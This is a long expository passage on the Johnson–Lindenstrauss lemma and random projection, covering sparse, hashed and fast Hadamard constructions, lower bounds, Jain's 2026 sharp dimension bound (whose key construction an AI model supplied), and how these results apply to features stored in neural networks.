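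The argument uses n one-hot vectors, so it needs inputs with at least n coordinates. In *Sparse Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2023), Høgsgaard, Kamma and colleagues point out that real data often have far fewer. One collection of 1.6 million tweets contains only 37,129 different words once rare ones are removed. In such data, most difference vectors must have many small coordinates, which makes their lengths easier to preserve. Høgsgaard and colleagues use this to reduce s somewhat when D is much smaller than n. They also extend the lower bound to this case, using different hard vectors that each spread their length equally over about log n / log D coordinates. The reduction does not apply to stored features, because each feature has its own one-hot vector, so n equals D.

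### Feature hashing

Programmers were using an even sparser matrix before any of this theory was complete. In feature hashing, each column has a single nonzero entry, +1 or −1, in a random row. A program processes a text by adding or subtracting each word's count at that word's position in a table of d numbers. In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) used this method for spam filtering, with a very large number of separate tasks sharing one table, and reported good classification. They explained this theoretically by arguing that different tasks are unlikely to interfere much. However, Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós found an error in the 2009 paper's proof of its bound on how well hashing preserves lengths.

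No such bound can hold for all vectors when d is moderate. Two one-hot vectors land in the same row with probability 1/d, and then their overlap is 1 or −1 instead of 0. With a million one-hot vectors and 11,842 rows, we expect about 42 million pairs to share a row.

Hashing works much better on vectors whose length is spread over many coordinates. Suppose a text has w different words, each appearing once, and its vector is scaled to length 1. Each nonzero coordinate is then 1/√w, and a collision between two words changes the squared length by 2/w, which is an error of 100% for w = 2 and 2% for w = 100. With 100 words, an error above 10% would require more than five collisions that change the squared length in the same direction. A text of this length hashed into 11,842 rows has fewer than one collision on average.

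The variance of the squared length is at most 2/d for every vector of length 1, about the same as for a Gaussian matrix, but the errors are distributed differently. A two-word text almost always keeps its exact length, but occasionally its squared length drops to zero or doubles. By Chebyshev's inequality, d = 2/(ε²δ) is enough for any single vector, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the failure probability. A 10% tolerance and a 1% failure probability require 20,000 rows, which may be acceptable, but δ = 10⁻¹² at the same tolerance requires 200 trillion.

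In *Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick* (2018), Freksen, Kamma and Larsen determined, up to a constant factor, how spread out a vector has to be when d is smaller than this. Ignoring logarithms, the ratio of the vector's largest coordinate to its length can be at most about √ε. *Chromatic Learning for Sparse Datasets* (2020) turns this into a rule for texts, under which a text needs at least ten words for an error of one tenth. The omitted logarithms matter when failures have to be very rare. At d = 11,842 and δ = 10⁻¹², they raise the requirement from ten words to several hundred, ignoring constant factors. In experiments, Freksen, Kamma and Larsen found that hashing works on a wider range of vectors than the theorem guarantees. In *Understanding Sparse JL for Feature Hashing* (2019), Jagadeesan extended the condition to several nonzeros per column and found that vectors can then be considerably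 less spread out.

### Spreading a vector out before sampling it

In 2006, Nir Ailon and Bernard Chazelle avoided restricting the inputs by spreading each one out first. Their method changes the sign of each coordinate at random, applies a fixed rotation-like matrix called a Hadamard matrix, and then multiplies by a very sparse random matrix.

For four coordinates, the Hadamard matrix H is ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The rows of H are orthogonal and have length 1, so H preserves the length of every vector. In the table below, the random signs are +, −, + and +.

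| Input | After the signs | After the Hadamard matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (−½, ½, −½, ½) |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, −½, ½) |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) | (−0.1, 0.7, −0.1, 0.7) |

We can now reduce four dimensions to two by keeping any two coordinates and multiplying them by √2. For the one-hot vector in the first row, this gives a squared length of 1, whichever two we keep. Sampling the original vector in the same way would have given 0 or 2.

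The second row shows why the signs are needed. Without them, H would turn (½, ½, ½, ½) into (1, 0, 0, 0), the worst possible vector to sample from. The signs are not very reliable in four dimensions. Half of the 16 sign patterns still turn this input into a one-hot vector, and in the third row, keeping the first and third coordinates gives a squared length of only 0.04.

Such accidents are rare in high dimensions. If the input vector has length 1, each coordinate of the result is a sum of the input coordinates with random signs, divided by √D, so it is unlikely to be many times larger than 1/√D. For D = 2²⁰, about a million, the probability that every coordinate of the result is below 0.0075 in absolute value is more than 99.9999%.

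The Hadamard matrix has no zeros, but multiplying by it is quick. In four dimensions, the method is to take the sum and difference of each of two pairs of coordinates, do the same to the results, and divide by 2. For D coordinates this takes about D log₂ D additions and subtractions, or 21 million for D = 2²⁰. Applying an unstructured dense matrix with 11,842 rows would take 12.4 billion multiplications.

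Each entry of the last matrix is a Gaussian number with a small probability and otherwise zero, so each output mixes a few randomly chosen coordinates instead of picking out just one. Ailon and Chazelle proved that the number of nonzeros per row only needs to be proportional to ln² n, regardless of D. For a million points, ln² n is 191. The total running time is then proportional to D ln D + d ln² n.

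In *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster*, Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2022) showed that the last matrix can be sparser still. If ε is small compared with 1/ln n, up to a further logarithm, about ln n nonzeros per row are enough (14 instead of 191, ignoring constants). The algorithm is the same, and the gain comes from the proof. Both proofs use the amount of squared length that each row captures. Ailon and Chazelle bounded the sum of the squares of these amounts by assuming that every row was as bad as the worst one, while Fandina and colleagues bounded the sum directly. They also found a vector for which no sparser matrix reaches the required failure probability. They point out that any given list might still contain few such vectors, and Høgsgaard and colleagues later made this kind of argument for sparse matrices.

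Spreading out the input wastes computation when the input has few nonzero entries. Projecting a tweet with 12 different words from a vocabulary of 37,129 takes about 15,000 multiplications with a sparse matrix that has a tenth of its entries nonzero. The Hadamard method must pad the vector to 65,536 coordinates and then takes about a million additions and subtractions.

Reusing random numbers in other structured matrices can increase the number of dimensions needed. In a Toeplitz matrix, all entries along each diagonal are equal, so d + D − 1 random signs fill the matrix. Combined with random signs on the input, it preserves lengths and can be applied in time proportional to D log D. However, Freksen and Larsen proved that some vectors require d proportional to log²(1/δ)/ε², a factor of log(1/δ) more than with a matrix of independent entries.

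Nobody has found a method that preserves the optimal d and runs in time proportional to D in general. *Barriers for Faster Dimensionality Reduction* (Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2022) partly explains why. It considers algorithms in which each step adds two earlier numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient of size at most 1. Morgenstern had shown that multiplying by a matrix this way takes at least as many steps as the base-2 logarithm of the largest determinant of any square block of the matrix. (A determinant measures how much a matrix expands volume.) Most known projections multiply the input by a matrix of fairly large numbers this way, then divide the result by about √d. That matrix must contain a square block whose determinant is about d raised to a power proportional to d, so the algorithm takes at least on the order of d log d steps.

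When D is only a constant factor larger than d, this rules out a running time proportional to D for most known designs. It does not rule out algorithms with large coefficients, or nonlinear ones. Proving a bound without such restrictions would solve a major open problem about linear circuits.

### Kac's random walk

Ailon and Chazelle also suggested a simpler method, which they could not prove correct. It repeatedly picks two coordinates at random and rotates them by a random angle. After enough steps, it keeps the first d coordinates and multiplies them by √(D/d). For example, rotating the first two coordinates of (1, 0, 0, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and two more rotations can turn this into (½, ½, ½, ½). The Hadamard method also mixes coordinates in pairs, but on a fixed schedule. Mark Kac had studied the process of random rotations in the 1950s while trying to simplify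 the equations for gases.

If the process runs long enough, it produces a uniformly random rotation, and the original proof of the lemma applies. But a rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 independent angles, and each step supplies only one, so this takes on the order of D² steps, about a trillion for D = 2²⁰. Ailon and Chazelle conjectured that the lemma needs only about D log D steps plus a term that depends on n and ε. Jain, Pillai and colleagues essentially proved this in 2022.

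In August 2026, Pillai, Smith and Vaikuntanathan found a more general reason in *On the Pseudo-Mixing of Kac's Walk*. They compared the matrix after a limited number of steps with a uniformly random rotation, using polynomials in the matrix entries as tests. A polynomial distinguishes the two if its average values for the two matrices differ by at least about as much as it typically varies. They proved that no polynomial of degree r or less can distinguish them after about Dr² steps, up to logarithmic factors. The lemma follows quickly because the squared length of a projected vector is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and one can use its powers up to about log(1/δ) to bound the probability of a large error.

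So a matrix can be far from uniformly random and still behave like a random one for this purpose. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir conjecture that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two. Pillai and colleagues do not expect a full proof soon, because it would show that P ≠ NP.

The number of steps can't fall much below D log D, again because of one-hot vectors. With far fewer steps, some coordinate will probably never take part in a rotation. If that coordinate isn't among the d we keep, the projection maps its one-hot vector to zero.

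### One bit per coordinate

Random projection also has a direct use inside language models. To produce the next token, a model takes the inner products of a query vector with the key vectors of all earlier tokens. It stores the keys in a cache, which uses a lot of memory for long texts. Quantized Johnson–Lindenstrauss (QJL) multiplies each key by a Gaussian matrix and stores only the signs of the results, one bit each, plus the key's length. It projects the query with the same matrix but doesn't reduce the results to signs. After suitable scaling, the inner product of the projected query with the stored signs equals the original inner product on average.

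The Gaussian matrix is again the slow part, so *Fast Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Korakitis and Nakos, 2026) replaces it with Hadamard matrices. Its simplest attempt multiplies each coordinate by its own Gaussian number, applies a Hadamard matrix and keeps d of the results. Each result has the right distribution on its own, but if the query and the key are both the one-hot vector with a 1 in the first position, every result is plus or minus the same Gaussian number g₁. The estimate of the inner product of the query and key is √(π/2)|g₁|. The correct answer is 1, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.76 however many results we keep.

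Korakitis and Nakos avoid this by first spreading the vectors out with random signs and another Hadamard matrix, then adding more randomness in one of two ways. One version adds Gaussian noise to the projected key before taking signs, and needs d proportional to log²(D/δ)/ε². The other shuffles the coordinates between the two Hadamard matrices, and needs d proportional only to log(D/δ)/ε², if d isn't too large. Both run in time proportional to D log D. For any fixed query and key, the error is at most ε times the product of their lengths with probability at least 1 − δ.

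### Features that touch few neurons

A feature direction can therefore involve a small fraction of a layer's neurons and still be almost orthogonal to a very large number of other feature directions. In the polynomial example, each feature uses only 31 of the 961 neurons, but each neuron takes part in 29,791 features. So counting the features a neuron responds to, as research on single neurons tries to do, doesn't tell us how many neurons a feature uses.

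The lower bound also applies to neurons. If there are more than ten times as many features as neurons and overlaps are at most 0.1, the features can't all be stored in one neuron each, or even in four neurons each with equal weight. The bound depends on the choice of axes, because a rotation can turn a sparse direction into a dense one. It is therefore more meaningful for a layer of neurons than for the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special role.

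Directions can be nearly orthogonal without any randomness, but the signs of their overlaps matter when many features are active. The polynomial matrix has no negative entries, so none of its overlaps is negative, and they average about 1/31. If 31 randomly chosen features are active at full strength, probing for an absent feature with its own direction gives a reading of about 1, the same as if that feature alone were active. If we give every nonzero entry a random sign, the overlaps still can't exceed 3/31 in size, but their contributions mostly cancel, so the reading averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

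Sparse directions are also less efficient if we want a guarantee for every combination of active features. Suppose a matrix with n columns must preserve, up to a small constant tolerance, the length of every vector with at most k nonzero entries. The smallest number of rows that allows this is proportional to k log(n/k). Nelson and Nguyễn proved that, for almost all values of k, a matrix of this size must have a column with a constant fraction of nonzero entries.

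## Lower bounds and the sharp dimension, 2003–2026

The results so far show how many dimensions are enough, but not whether a better map could use far fewer. A lower bound settles this by giving a set of points that no map into fewer dimensions can keep within the allowed distortion. For stored features, it limits how many directions fit into a given width, whether they come from a random matrix, an error-correcting code or training.

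Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved the first lower bound in their 1984 paper by comparing volumes. In a simple version of the argument, n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions have overlaps of at most ½, so any two of their tips are at least 1 apart. Balls of radius ½ around the tips then don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 3/2 around the origin. The large ball has 3^d times the volume of a small one, so n is at most 3^d. The number of dimensions must therefore grow at least in proportion to ln n, and a million vectors need at least 13 dimensions.

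We learn much less about the tolerance from volumes. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculated a similar limit from areas on a sphere. In 768 dimensions, it allows about 3 × 10¹¹⁸ directions with overlaps of at most 0.01, and about 7 × 10¹¹⁶ exactly orthogonal directions, although the true maximum for the latter is 768.

### The rank bound

Considering all the overlaps together gives a much better limit. In 2003 Alon gave a short proof in *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics, Part I*, prompted by Moses Charikar's question of how many nearly orthogonal unit vectors fit into d dimensions. Let G be the n × n matrix of overlaps between n directions, with ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is a direction's squared length, which is 1. Suppose every other entry is at most ε in absolute value.

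The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. G has rank at most d because its entries are inner products of vectors in d dimensions. Since G is symmetric, it has n eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along n mutually orthogonal axes. The number of nonzero eigenvalues equals the rank. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries.

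So at most d nonzero numbers add up to n. The sum of their squares is smallest when there are d of them and each equals n/d, which makes it n²/d. But the squares of the entries of G add up to at most n + n(n − 1)ε². Therefore n²/d ≤ n + n(n − 1)ε², or

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ε²).

Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

Lloyd Welch had published this second form in 1974, in a paper on the correlation of signals. For n = 3 and d = 2 it gives ε ≥ ½, so no three directions in a plane can have a smaller ε than the triangle's.

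Because the proof sums squared overlaps, it also shows that the root mean square overlap of any n directions is at least the value on the right. For a million directions in 768 dimensions, this bound is 0.03607, while random directions have a root mean square overlap of 1/√768, or 0.03608. A better arrangement than random can therefore reduce the largest overlaps but can barely reduce the root mean square.

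Alon's proof also works when the matrix entries aren't overlaps. Suppose each feature i has its own probe bᵢ, scaled to give a reading of 1 for that feature. The matrix of readings ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ also has ones on the diagonal and rank at most d. It need not be symmetric, but the same calculation works with singular values in place of eigenvalues. Better probes therefore can't reduce the root mean square interference between single features below Welch's bound.

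### Angles within one degree of a right angle

Suppose we want directions in 100 dimensions with every angle between 89 and 91 degrees. The largest allowed overlap is cos 89°, or about 0.01745, and its square is 0.0003046. The rank bound becomes

n ≤ 100 × (1 − 0.0003046) / (1 − 100 × 0.0003046) = 103.1,

so at most 103 directions fit.

The true maximum is 102. A bound by Bukh and Cox, which is slightly stronger when n is just above d, rules out 103 because it requires some pair of 103 directions in 100 dimensions to overlap by at least 0.0178. *Game of Sloanes* (2019), a catalogue of the best known arrangements of this kind, reports that this bound beats the other known bounds only when n exceeds d by at most about √d.

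In 100 dimensions, 102 unit vectors can be arranged so that every pair is within 0.86 degrees of a right angle. The vectors form three groups of 34, with an inner product of −1/67 between two vectors in the same group and +1/67 between two in different groups. The matrix of these inner products has no negative eigenvalues and exactly two that are zero, so vectors with these inner products exist in 100 dimensions.

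Allowing angles to differ from 90° by up to one degree adds only two directions to the 100 that can be exactly orthogonal. In 1,000 dimensions, the same tolerance allows at most 1,437 directions. The rank bound stops limiting n only when d reaches 1/ε², which is about 3,283 for a one-degree tolerance.

A later survey by Alon, *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, derives a convenient rule from the same inequality. If no overlap exceeds 1/(w√d) for some w greater than 1, then n is less than d × w²/(w² − 1). Alon applies the rule to codes, but it holds for any set of directions. With w = √2, n is less than 2d. At GPT-2's width of 768, this means fewer than 1,536 directions with overlaps of at most 0.0255, and the full inequality allows at most 831 with overlaps of at most 0.01. A network that stores many times more features than it has dimensions must have some overlaps at least about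 as large as the typical overlap of random directions.

### Powers of overlaps

Once ε exceeds 1/√d, the rank bound no longer limits n. To get further, Alon raised every entry of the matrix to a power p. The 1s on the diagonal don't change, but an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01 for p = 2 and 0.001 for p = 3.

The rank goes up, but only by a limited amount. In two dimensions, for example,

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂².

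The squared overlap (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² is the inner product of (u₁², √2·u₁u₂, u₂²) and (v₁², √2·v₁v₂, v₂²), so squared overlaps in two dimensions are ordinary overlaps in three. In general, pth powers of overlaps in d dimensions are ordinary overlaps in a space whose dimension is the number of ways to choose p of the d coordinates, with repeats allowed and order ignored. For p = 3, this number is d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6.

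If a million directions have overlaps of at most 0.1, their cubed overlaps are at most 0.001, and by the rank bound the matrix of cubed overlaps has rank at least 500,001. In 143 dimensions that rank is at most 497,640, so the directions need at least 144 dimensions. The polynomial construction from the previous section fits 923,521 directions with slightly smaller overlaps into 961 dimensions, so the minimum for about a million directions is probably between 144 and 961.

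For general n and ε, Alon chose p to be about ln n / (2 ln(1/ε)), which makes the largest off-diagonal entry 1/√n. The result is that d must be at least a constant times

ln n / (ε² ln(1/ε)).

Welch's 1974 inequality already included powers, and Larsen and Nelson point out that the same bound follows from it. Alon's version is more general because it also covers matrices of readings from separate probes.

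Alon's bound gives a lower bound for the lemma. If a map approximately preserves the distances among the origin and n one-hot vectors, then the images of the one-hot vectors, measured from the image of the origin, have lengths close to 1 and overlaps close to 0. A nonlinear map has no advantage here, because a matrix with these measured images as its columns gives the same distances. Alon's bound is smaller than the lemma's ln n / ε² by a factor of ln(1/ε), up to constants, so either the lemma uses more dimensions than necessary or some other list of points needs more dimensions than this one.

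### Where codes beat random projection

For one-hot vectors, the lemma uses more dimensions than necessary when ε is very small, as the polynomial construction shows. Polynomials of degree at most g modulo a prime P give P^(g+1) directions in P² dimensions, with overlaps of at most g/P. Keeping the overlaps within ε requires P to be about g/ε, so d is about g²/ε². To get n directions, g only has to be about ln n / ln(1/ε), because each extra degree multiplies the number of polynomials by P.

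*The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (Larsen and Nelson, 2014) gives an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed for one-hot vectors. The bound is proportional to 1/ε² times the smaller of ln n and (ln n / ln(1/ε))². If ε is below some fixed negative power of n, such as n^(−1/4), the ratio ln n / ln(1/ε) can't exceed a constant, so the bound is proportional to 1/ε², with no factor of ln n.

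For comparison, directions can be chosen at random, with each entry a random sign divided by √d. By Hoeffding's inequality, two of them overlap by more than ε in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). By the union bound, n such directions can have all their pairwise overlaps within ε if d is at least 4 ln n / ε². For a million directions and ε = 0.01, this is about 553,000 dimensions.

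A construction from polynomials needs far fewer dimensions. It uses arithmetic modulo 211, with one block of 211 rows for each of 200 values of t. Polynomials of degree 2 or less then give more than nine million directions in 42,200 dimensions, with overlaps of at most 2/200 = 0.01. By the rank bound, even a million directions need at least 9,901 dimensions at this tolerance, so the construction is within a factor of five of the best possible.

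The difference also matters at the widths of actual models. Luisto applied a common textbook version of the lemma to 768 dimensions, allowing overlaps of up to 1/3, and found that it guarantees only 13 directions, even though 768 orthogonal ones exist. Luisto notes that this is partly because the lemma preserves the distances between the points in any list, which is more than we need. For the same width and overlap, the calculation for random signs guarantees about 1.8 billion directions. Its exponent is eight times larger because it bounds the overlaps directly instead of deriving them from distances.

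But at a maximum overlap of 0.1, even the direct calculation guarantees only six directions in 768 dimensions. Polynomials of degree 2 or less modulo 37, with 20 values of t, give 50,653 directions in 740 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.1. So 768 dimensions have room for tens of thousands of nearly orthogonal directions, but the usual proof with a random matrix doesn't show it.

Codes like these were one reason to suspect that the lemma could be improved for every list of points. One-hot vectors gave the strongest lower bound known at the time, but they turned out to need fewer dimensions than the lemma provides. Proving the lemma optimal required finding a list that needs more dimensions than one-hot vectors do.

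### Random vectors against linear maps

Larsen and Nelson first found one that is hard for linear maps. It consists of D one-hot vectors and about D³ random Gaussian vectors in D dimensions. Suppose that a matrix A with d rows preserves all their lengths. The one-hot vectors force each column of A to have a length close to 1, so the eigenvalues of AᵀA add up to about D. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, so AᵀA contains the inner products of A's columns.)

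For a random Gaussian vector g, the squared length of Ag equals this sum on average, with a typical deviation proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With so many random vectors, at least one deviates by about √(ln D) times that amount. The tolerance allows a deviation of only about εD, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at most about ε²D² / ln D. As in Alon's proof, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero and they sum to D, so their squares sum to at least D²/d. Therefore d is at least proportional to ln D / ε², provided that D is at least that large.

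For every possible matrix, the random vectors must include one whose length the matrix distorts too much. There are infinitely many matrices, so Larsen and Nelson rounded the entries to get a finite list. D³ random vectors are enough to include such a vector for each matrix on the list.

All known proofs of the lemma used linear maps, so this result ruled out improving it by the usual methods, but not with nonlinear maps. Random Gaussian vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another, and for very small ε a nonlinear map can send them to a code in fewer dimensions.

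### Sums of features as the hard case

In 2017, Larsen and Nelson used a different list of vectors to remove the restriction to linear maps. The list contains the origin, D one-hot vectors, and many sums of k distinct one-hot vectors, where k = 1/(256ε²). They divide each sum by √k to give it length 1. Its inner product with a one-hot vector is then 1/√k = 16ε if that vector is in the sum, and 0 otherwise.

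For example, ε = 1/160 gives k = 100. The inner products are then 0.1 for the 100 members of S and 0 for all the others. A map f that preserves squared distances to within a fraction ε changes these inner products by at most 4ε, or 0.025. After mapping, members have an inner product of at least 0.075 with the sum and nonmembers have at most 0.025, so we can tell from the mapped points alone which one-hot vectors went into each sum.

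Each sum represents k features active at equal strength, and a linear map turns it into their activations, up to scale. Each feature's mapped one-hot vector serves as a probe, and thresholding its output shows whether the feature is present. So the list that proves the lemma optimal consists of sparse combinations of features, and the proof depends on being able to identify which features each combination contains.

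The rest of the proof counts possibilities. When k is much smaller than D, there are about D^k/k! ways to choose k one-hot vectors to sum. With D = 1,000,000 and k = 100, specifying one choice takes about 1,468 bits. The mapped points determine all the choices, so a description of these points must contain at least that many bits for each sum. If we can describe the points using a fixed number of bits per dimension, d can't be too small.

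Rounding the coordinates of the mapped points uses too many bits. An accuracy of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits per dimension, and the argument then gives no more than Alon's bound. Larsen and Nelson avoided this by storing rounded readings for the sums instead of rounded coordinates. Each sum has D readings, one for each mapped one-hot vector. Every reading is at most 22ε in size and is needed only to within ε, so the number of bits per reading stays constant as ε shrinks.

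The d coordinates of the mapped sum determine all the readings, so the possible lists of readings occupy only d dimensions, even though each list has many more than d entries. By another comparison of volumes, 45^d rounded lists are enough to approximate every possible list, so storing a rounded list takes about 5.5 bits per dimension. Even with rounding errors, members have readings of at least 9ε and nonmembers at most 7ε.

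The mapped one-hot vectors also have to be stored, and for these the coordinates are necessary. They cost about log₂(1/ε) bits per dimension, but Larsen and Nelson include so few of them that the total for the whole list is still proportional to nd. The sums alone require about k log₂(D/k) bits each, so d must be at least proportional to this number. Substituting 1/(256ε²) for k gives

d ≥ c · ln(ε²n) / ε²

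for some constant c. If ε is at least n^(−0.4999), ln(ε²n) is at least a fixed fraction of ln n, so this matches the lemma up to a constant.

The lower-bound proof doesn't depend on how f produces the mapped points, so it holds for any function f, linear or not, even one chosen after seeing the points. The dimension obtained from a random matrix and the union bound is therefore optimal for general lists of points, up to a constant factor.

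That constant is far from sharp. In the example with ε = 1/160, dividing 1,468 bits by 5.5 bits per dimension gives only about 270 dimensions, even if the list contains so many sums that the bits used for the one-hot vectors are negligible. The rank bound gives 6,281 for the million one-hot vectors alone. At ε = 0.1 the construction doesn't exist, because k would be less than 1. Larsen and Nelson's theorem shows how the required dimension grows with n and 1/ε, but the older rank bound may be more informative for a particular network.

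### Very small tolerances

The theorem leaves a gap when ε is close to 1/√n. Random projection is no help there, because ln n / ε² exceeds n, and any n points fit into n − 1 dimensions without error. In this range, Larsen and Nelson conjectured that a better map exists. They proposed that the number of dimensions needed for the worst list of n points in D dimensions is always proportional to

min{D, n − 1, ln(2 + ε²n) / ε²}.

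The new result replaces the logarithm of n with the logarithm of 2 + ε²n. For n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, ε²n is 100, and the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 4.6. The 2 only keeps the logarithm away from zero when ε²n is small.

Alon and Klartag (2016) proved in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction* that no map can do better than this formula for any ε of at least 2/√n. They also counted bits, but more directly. Suppose we want to store n vectors of length at most 1 and later recover any of their inner products to within ε. Let t = ln(2 + ε²n) / ε². They showed that vectors in t or more dimensions can require a number of bits proportional to nt, while vectors in ℓ dimensions, where ℓ is a small fraction of t, need far fewer. If we could always map the vectors into ℓ dimensions and approximately preserve their inner products, we could store them in fewer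 bits than they require.

Alon and Klartag also came close to constructing the better map. Given two lists of n vectors, they mapped both into a number of dimensions proportional to t while preserving every inner product between a vector in one list and a vector in the other. If one list contains feature directions and the other contains probes, these inner products determine the readings. However, their theorem doesn't cover inner products within a list or limit the lengths of the mapped vectors.

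They conjectured that the lengths could stay below a constant, and proved this for ε of about 1/√n. In that case, halving the number of dimensions is enough. But each halving may lengthen the vectors by a constant factor, so repeating it makes the errors build up too quickly.

### Halving the rank

Jain's *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (August 2026) proved Larsen and Nelson's conjecture using a repeatable halving method. The map in the proof is linear, although the conjecture allowed any map.

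Jain works with the matrix M = LᵀL instead of the map L. As in the proof with a Gaussian matrix, each vector u is the rescaled difference between two of the points. The squared length of Lu is uᵀMu. Any symmetric matrix M without negative eigenvalues can be written as LᵀL, where L needs only as many rows as the rank of M. So the task is to find such an M of low rank for which uᵀMu is close to 1 for every such u.

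Jain starts with the identity matrix I, which preserves all lengths but has full rank, and adds or subtracts a symmetric matrix Q with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. The squared length of a unit vector u becomes 1 + uᵀQu or 1 − uᵀQu. An eigenvalue of −1 in Q becomes 0 in I + Q, and an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0 in I − Q. If at least a quarter of the eigenvalues of Q are 1 or −1, then one of the two choices reduces the rank by at least an eighth.

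Later rounds do the same to the matrix left by the previous round, after a change of coordinates. Since 2 × (7/8)⁶ is about 0.9, six rounds are enough to reduce the rank from 2r to r.

We now need a matrix Q that has many eigenvalues at 1 or −1 and makes uᵀQu small for every u on the list. Jain finds one with a random walk. Q begins as the zero matrix and changes by small random steps. When an eigenvalue reaches 1 or −1, later steps do not change that eigenvalue or its axis. When uᵀQu reaches a chosen limit for some u on the list, later steps keep uᵀQu at that limit.

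If the current rank is q, a q × q symmetric matrix has q(q + 1)/2 entries that can vary independently. Holding uᵀQu fixed for one vector u removes at most one of these dimensions. As long as fewer than a quarter of the eigenvalues have reached 1 or −1, the walk can hold this value fixed for nearly q²/16 vectors and still have more than q²/5 dimensions to move in. The sum of the squares of Q's entries can't exceed q, because it equals the sum of the q squared eigenvalues, each at most 1. A walk with that many dimensions to move in would soon exceed this limit, so with high probability at least a quarter of the eigenvalues reach 1 or −1 first.

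### Why the walk beats a Gaussian matrix

For a Gaussian matrix and a list of m vectors, the union bound requires the probability of a large error to be below about 1/m for each vector. In Jain's walk, about q²/16 vectors may reach the limit, because the walk stops their errors from growing any further. The probability for each vector can be as high as about q²/m. For a reduction from 2r to r dimensions, this changes the error from about √(ln m / r) to

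√(ln(2 + m/r²) / r),

apart from constants.

For a million points, m is about 5 × 10¹¹. If r = 100,000, then m/r² is 50, and the logarithm falls from 26.9 to 4.0. This makes the error about 2.6 times smaller, if we ignore the constants in the two bounds.

Since m is about n²/2, the error is proportional to √(ln(2 + n/r) / r). Doubling r reduces it by a factor of at least √2, so when Jain repeats the halving, the early steps in high dimensions contribute less than the later ones. The total error is at most about 3.4 times the bound for the last step. Setting this equal to ε gives a final dimension proportional to ln(2 + ε²n) / ε². Together with Alon and Klartag's lower bound, this determines the optimal dimension up to a constant factor. It also proves the conjecture about bounded lengths, since a map that preserves the distances among both lists and the origin also preserves the inner products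 between the lists.

The smallest tolerance that d dimensions can guarantee for n stored features depends on n/d, the number of features per dimension. With a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the relevant logarithm is ln 102, or about 4.6, instead of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

The walk uses the list of points at every step, so the resulting map isn't a random projection. The improvement requires this dependence on the points. As Larsen and Nelson note, earlier work had shown that random maps chosen independently of the points need dimension proportional to ln n / ε², unless the original dimension is smaller. The walk can be turned into an efficient randomised algorithm, according to Jain, but the algorithm has to be run again for each new list.

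The constants make the theorem useless at the widths of current models. In the proof, the bound on the error in a round is at least 40 times √(ln(3 + m/r²) / r). Below about 175,000 dimensions, the bound is more than 0.1, and the proof then takes M to be the zero matrix, which maps every point to the origin. The largest width in Luisto's list of language models is 18,432, for Google's PaLM. Jain did not try to optimise the constants for such cases, and a more careful proof might do much better.

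### The part GPT-5.6 Sol played

The proof's central construction, a random walk, came from an AI model. Jain first prompted GPT 5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, to prove a repeatable version of Alon and Klartag's halving step. It failed, but the long exchange led Jain to earlier work on reducing the rank of matrices, including a paper by So, Ye and Zhang that treats the lemma as a rank-reduction problem. Jain then gave the newer GPT-5.6 Sol this formulation and the references and told it to find a suitable construction, and it returned the random walk.

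It adapted a walk that Lovett and Meka had developed for discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can divide a collection of objects into two groups. Their walk moves a list of numbers between −1 and 1 and freezes each number when it reaches either end. The new walk does this to the eigenvalues of a matrix. Jain notes that researchers had already used similar constructions to reduce the rank of matrices, and considers one by Tantipongpipat and colleagues perhaps the closest in appearance to the new walk.

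After Jain posted the paper, Or Zamir reported an earlier conversation in which GPT-5.6 Sol had produced essentially the same proof with less help. By Zamir's account, the human contribution was mostly to identify the goal of halving the rank. The model formulated the problem in terms of M itself and first found a different proof using Gaussian probability inequalities. When Zamir told it to look for a more combinatorial argument, it produced the same walk.

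## Random projection becomes a model of stored features, 2000–2022

In the 1990s, some researchers began to build models of memory and language by assigning a random vector to each item and storing combinations of items as sums. By 2022, interpretability researchers were using the same mathematics to explain trained networks, where nobody had assigned the vectors.

### Random indexing

One early application was measuring how similar words are in meaning. Latent semantic analysis, which Landauer and Dumais tested in 1997, starts from a table of how often each of 60,000 words occurs in each of 30,000 short texts. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. Comparing rows directly gave the right answer to 36% of four-option synonym questions from an English test. Landauer and Dumais raised this to 64% by first reducing each row to 300 numbers with singular value decomposition, which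 finds the directions along which the data vary most.

That calculation takes a lot of computing power, and adding new texts means repeating it. *Random Indexing of Text Samples for Latent Semantic Analysis* (Kanerva, Kristoferson and Holst, 2000) avoids it by giving each text a random "index vector" with 1,800 entries. Four entries are 1, four are −1 and the rest are 0. Each time a word occurs in a text, the method adds that text's index vector to the word's own vector.

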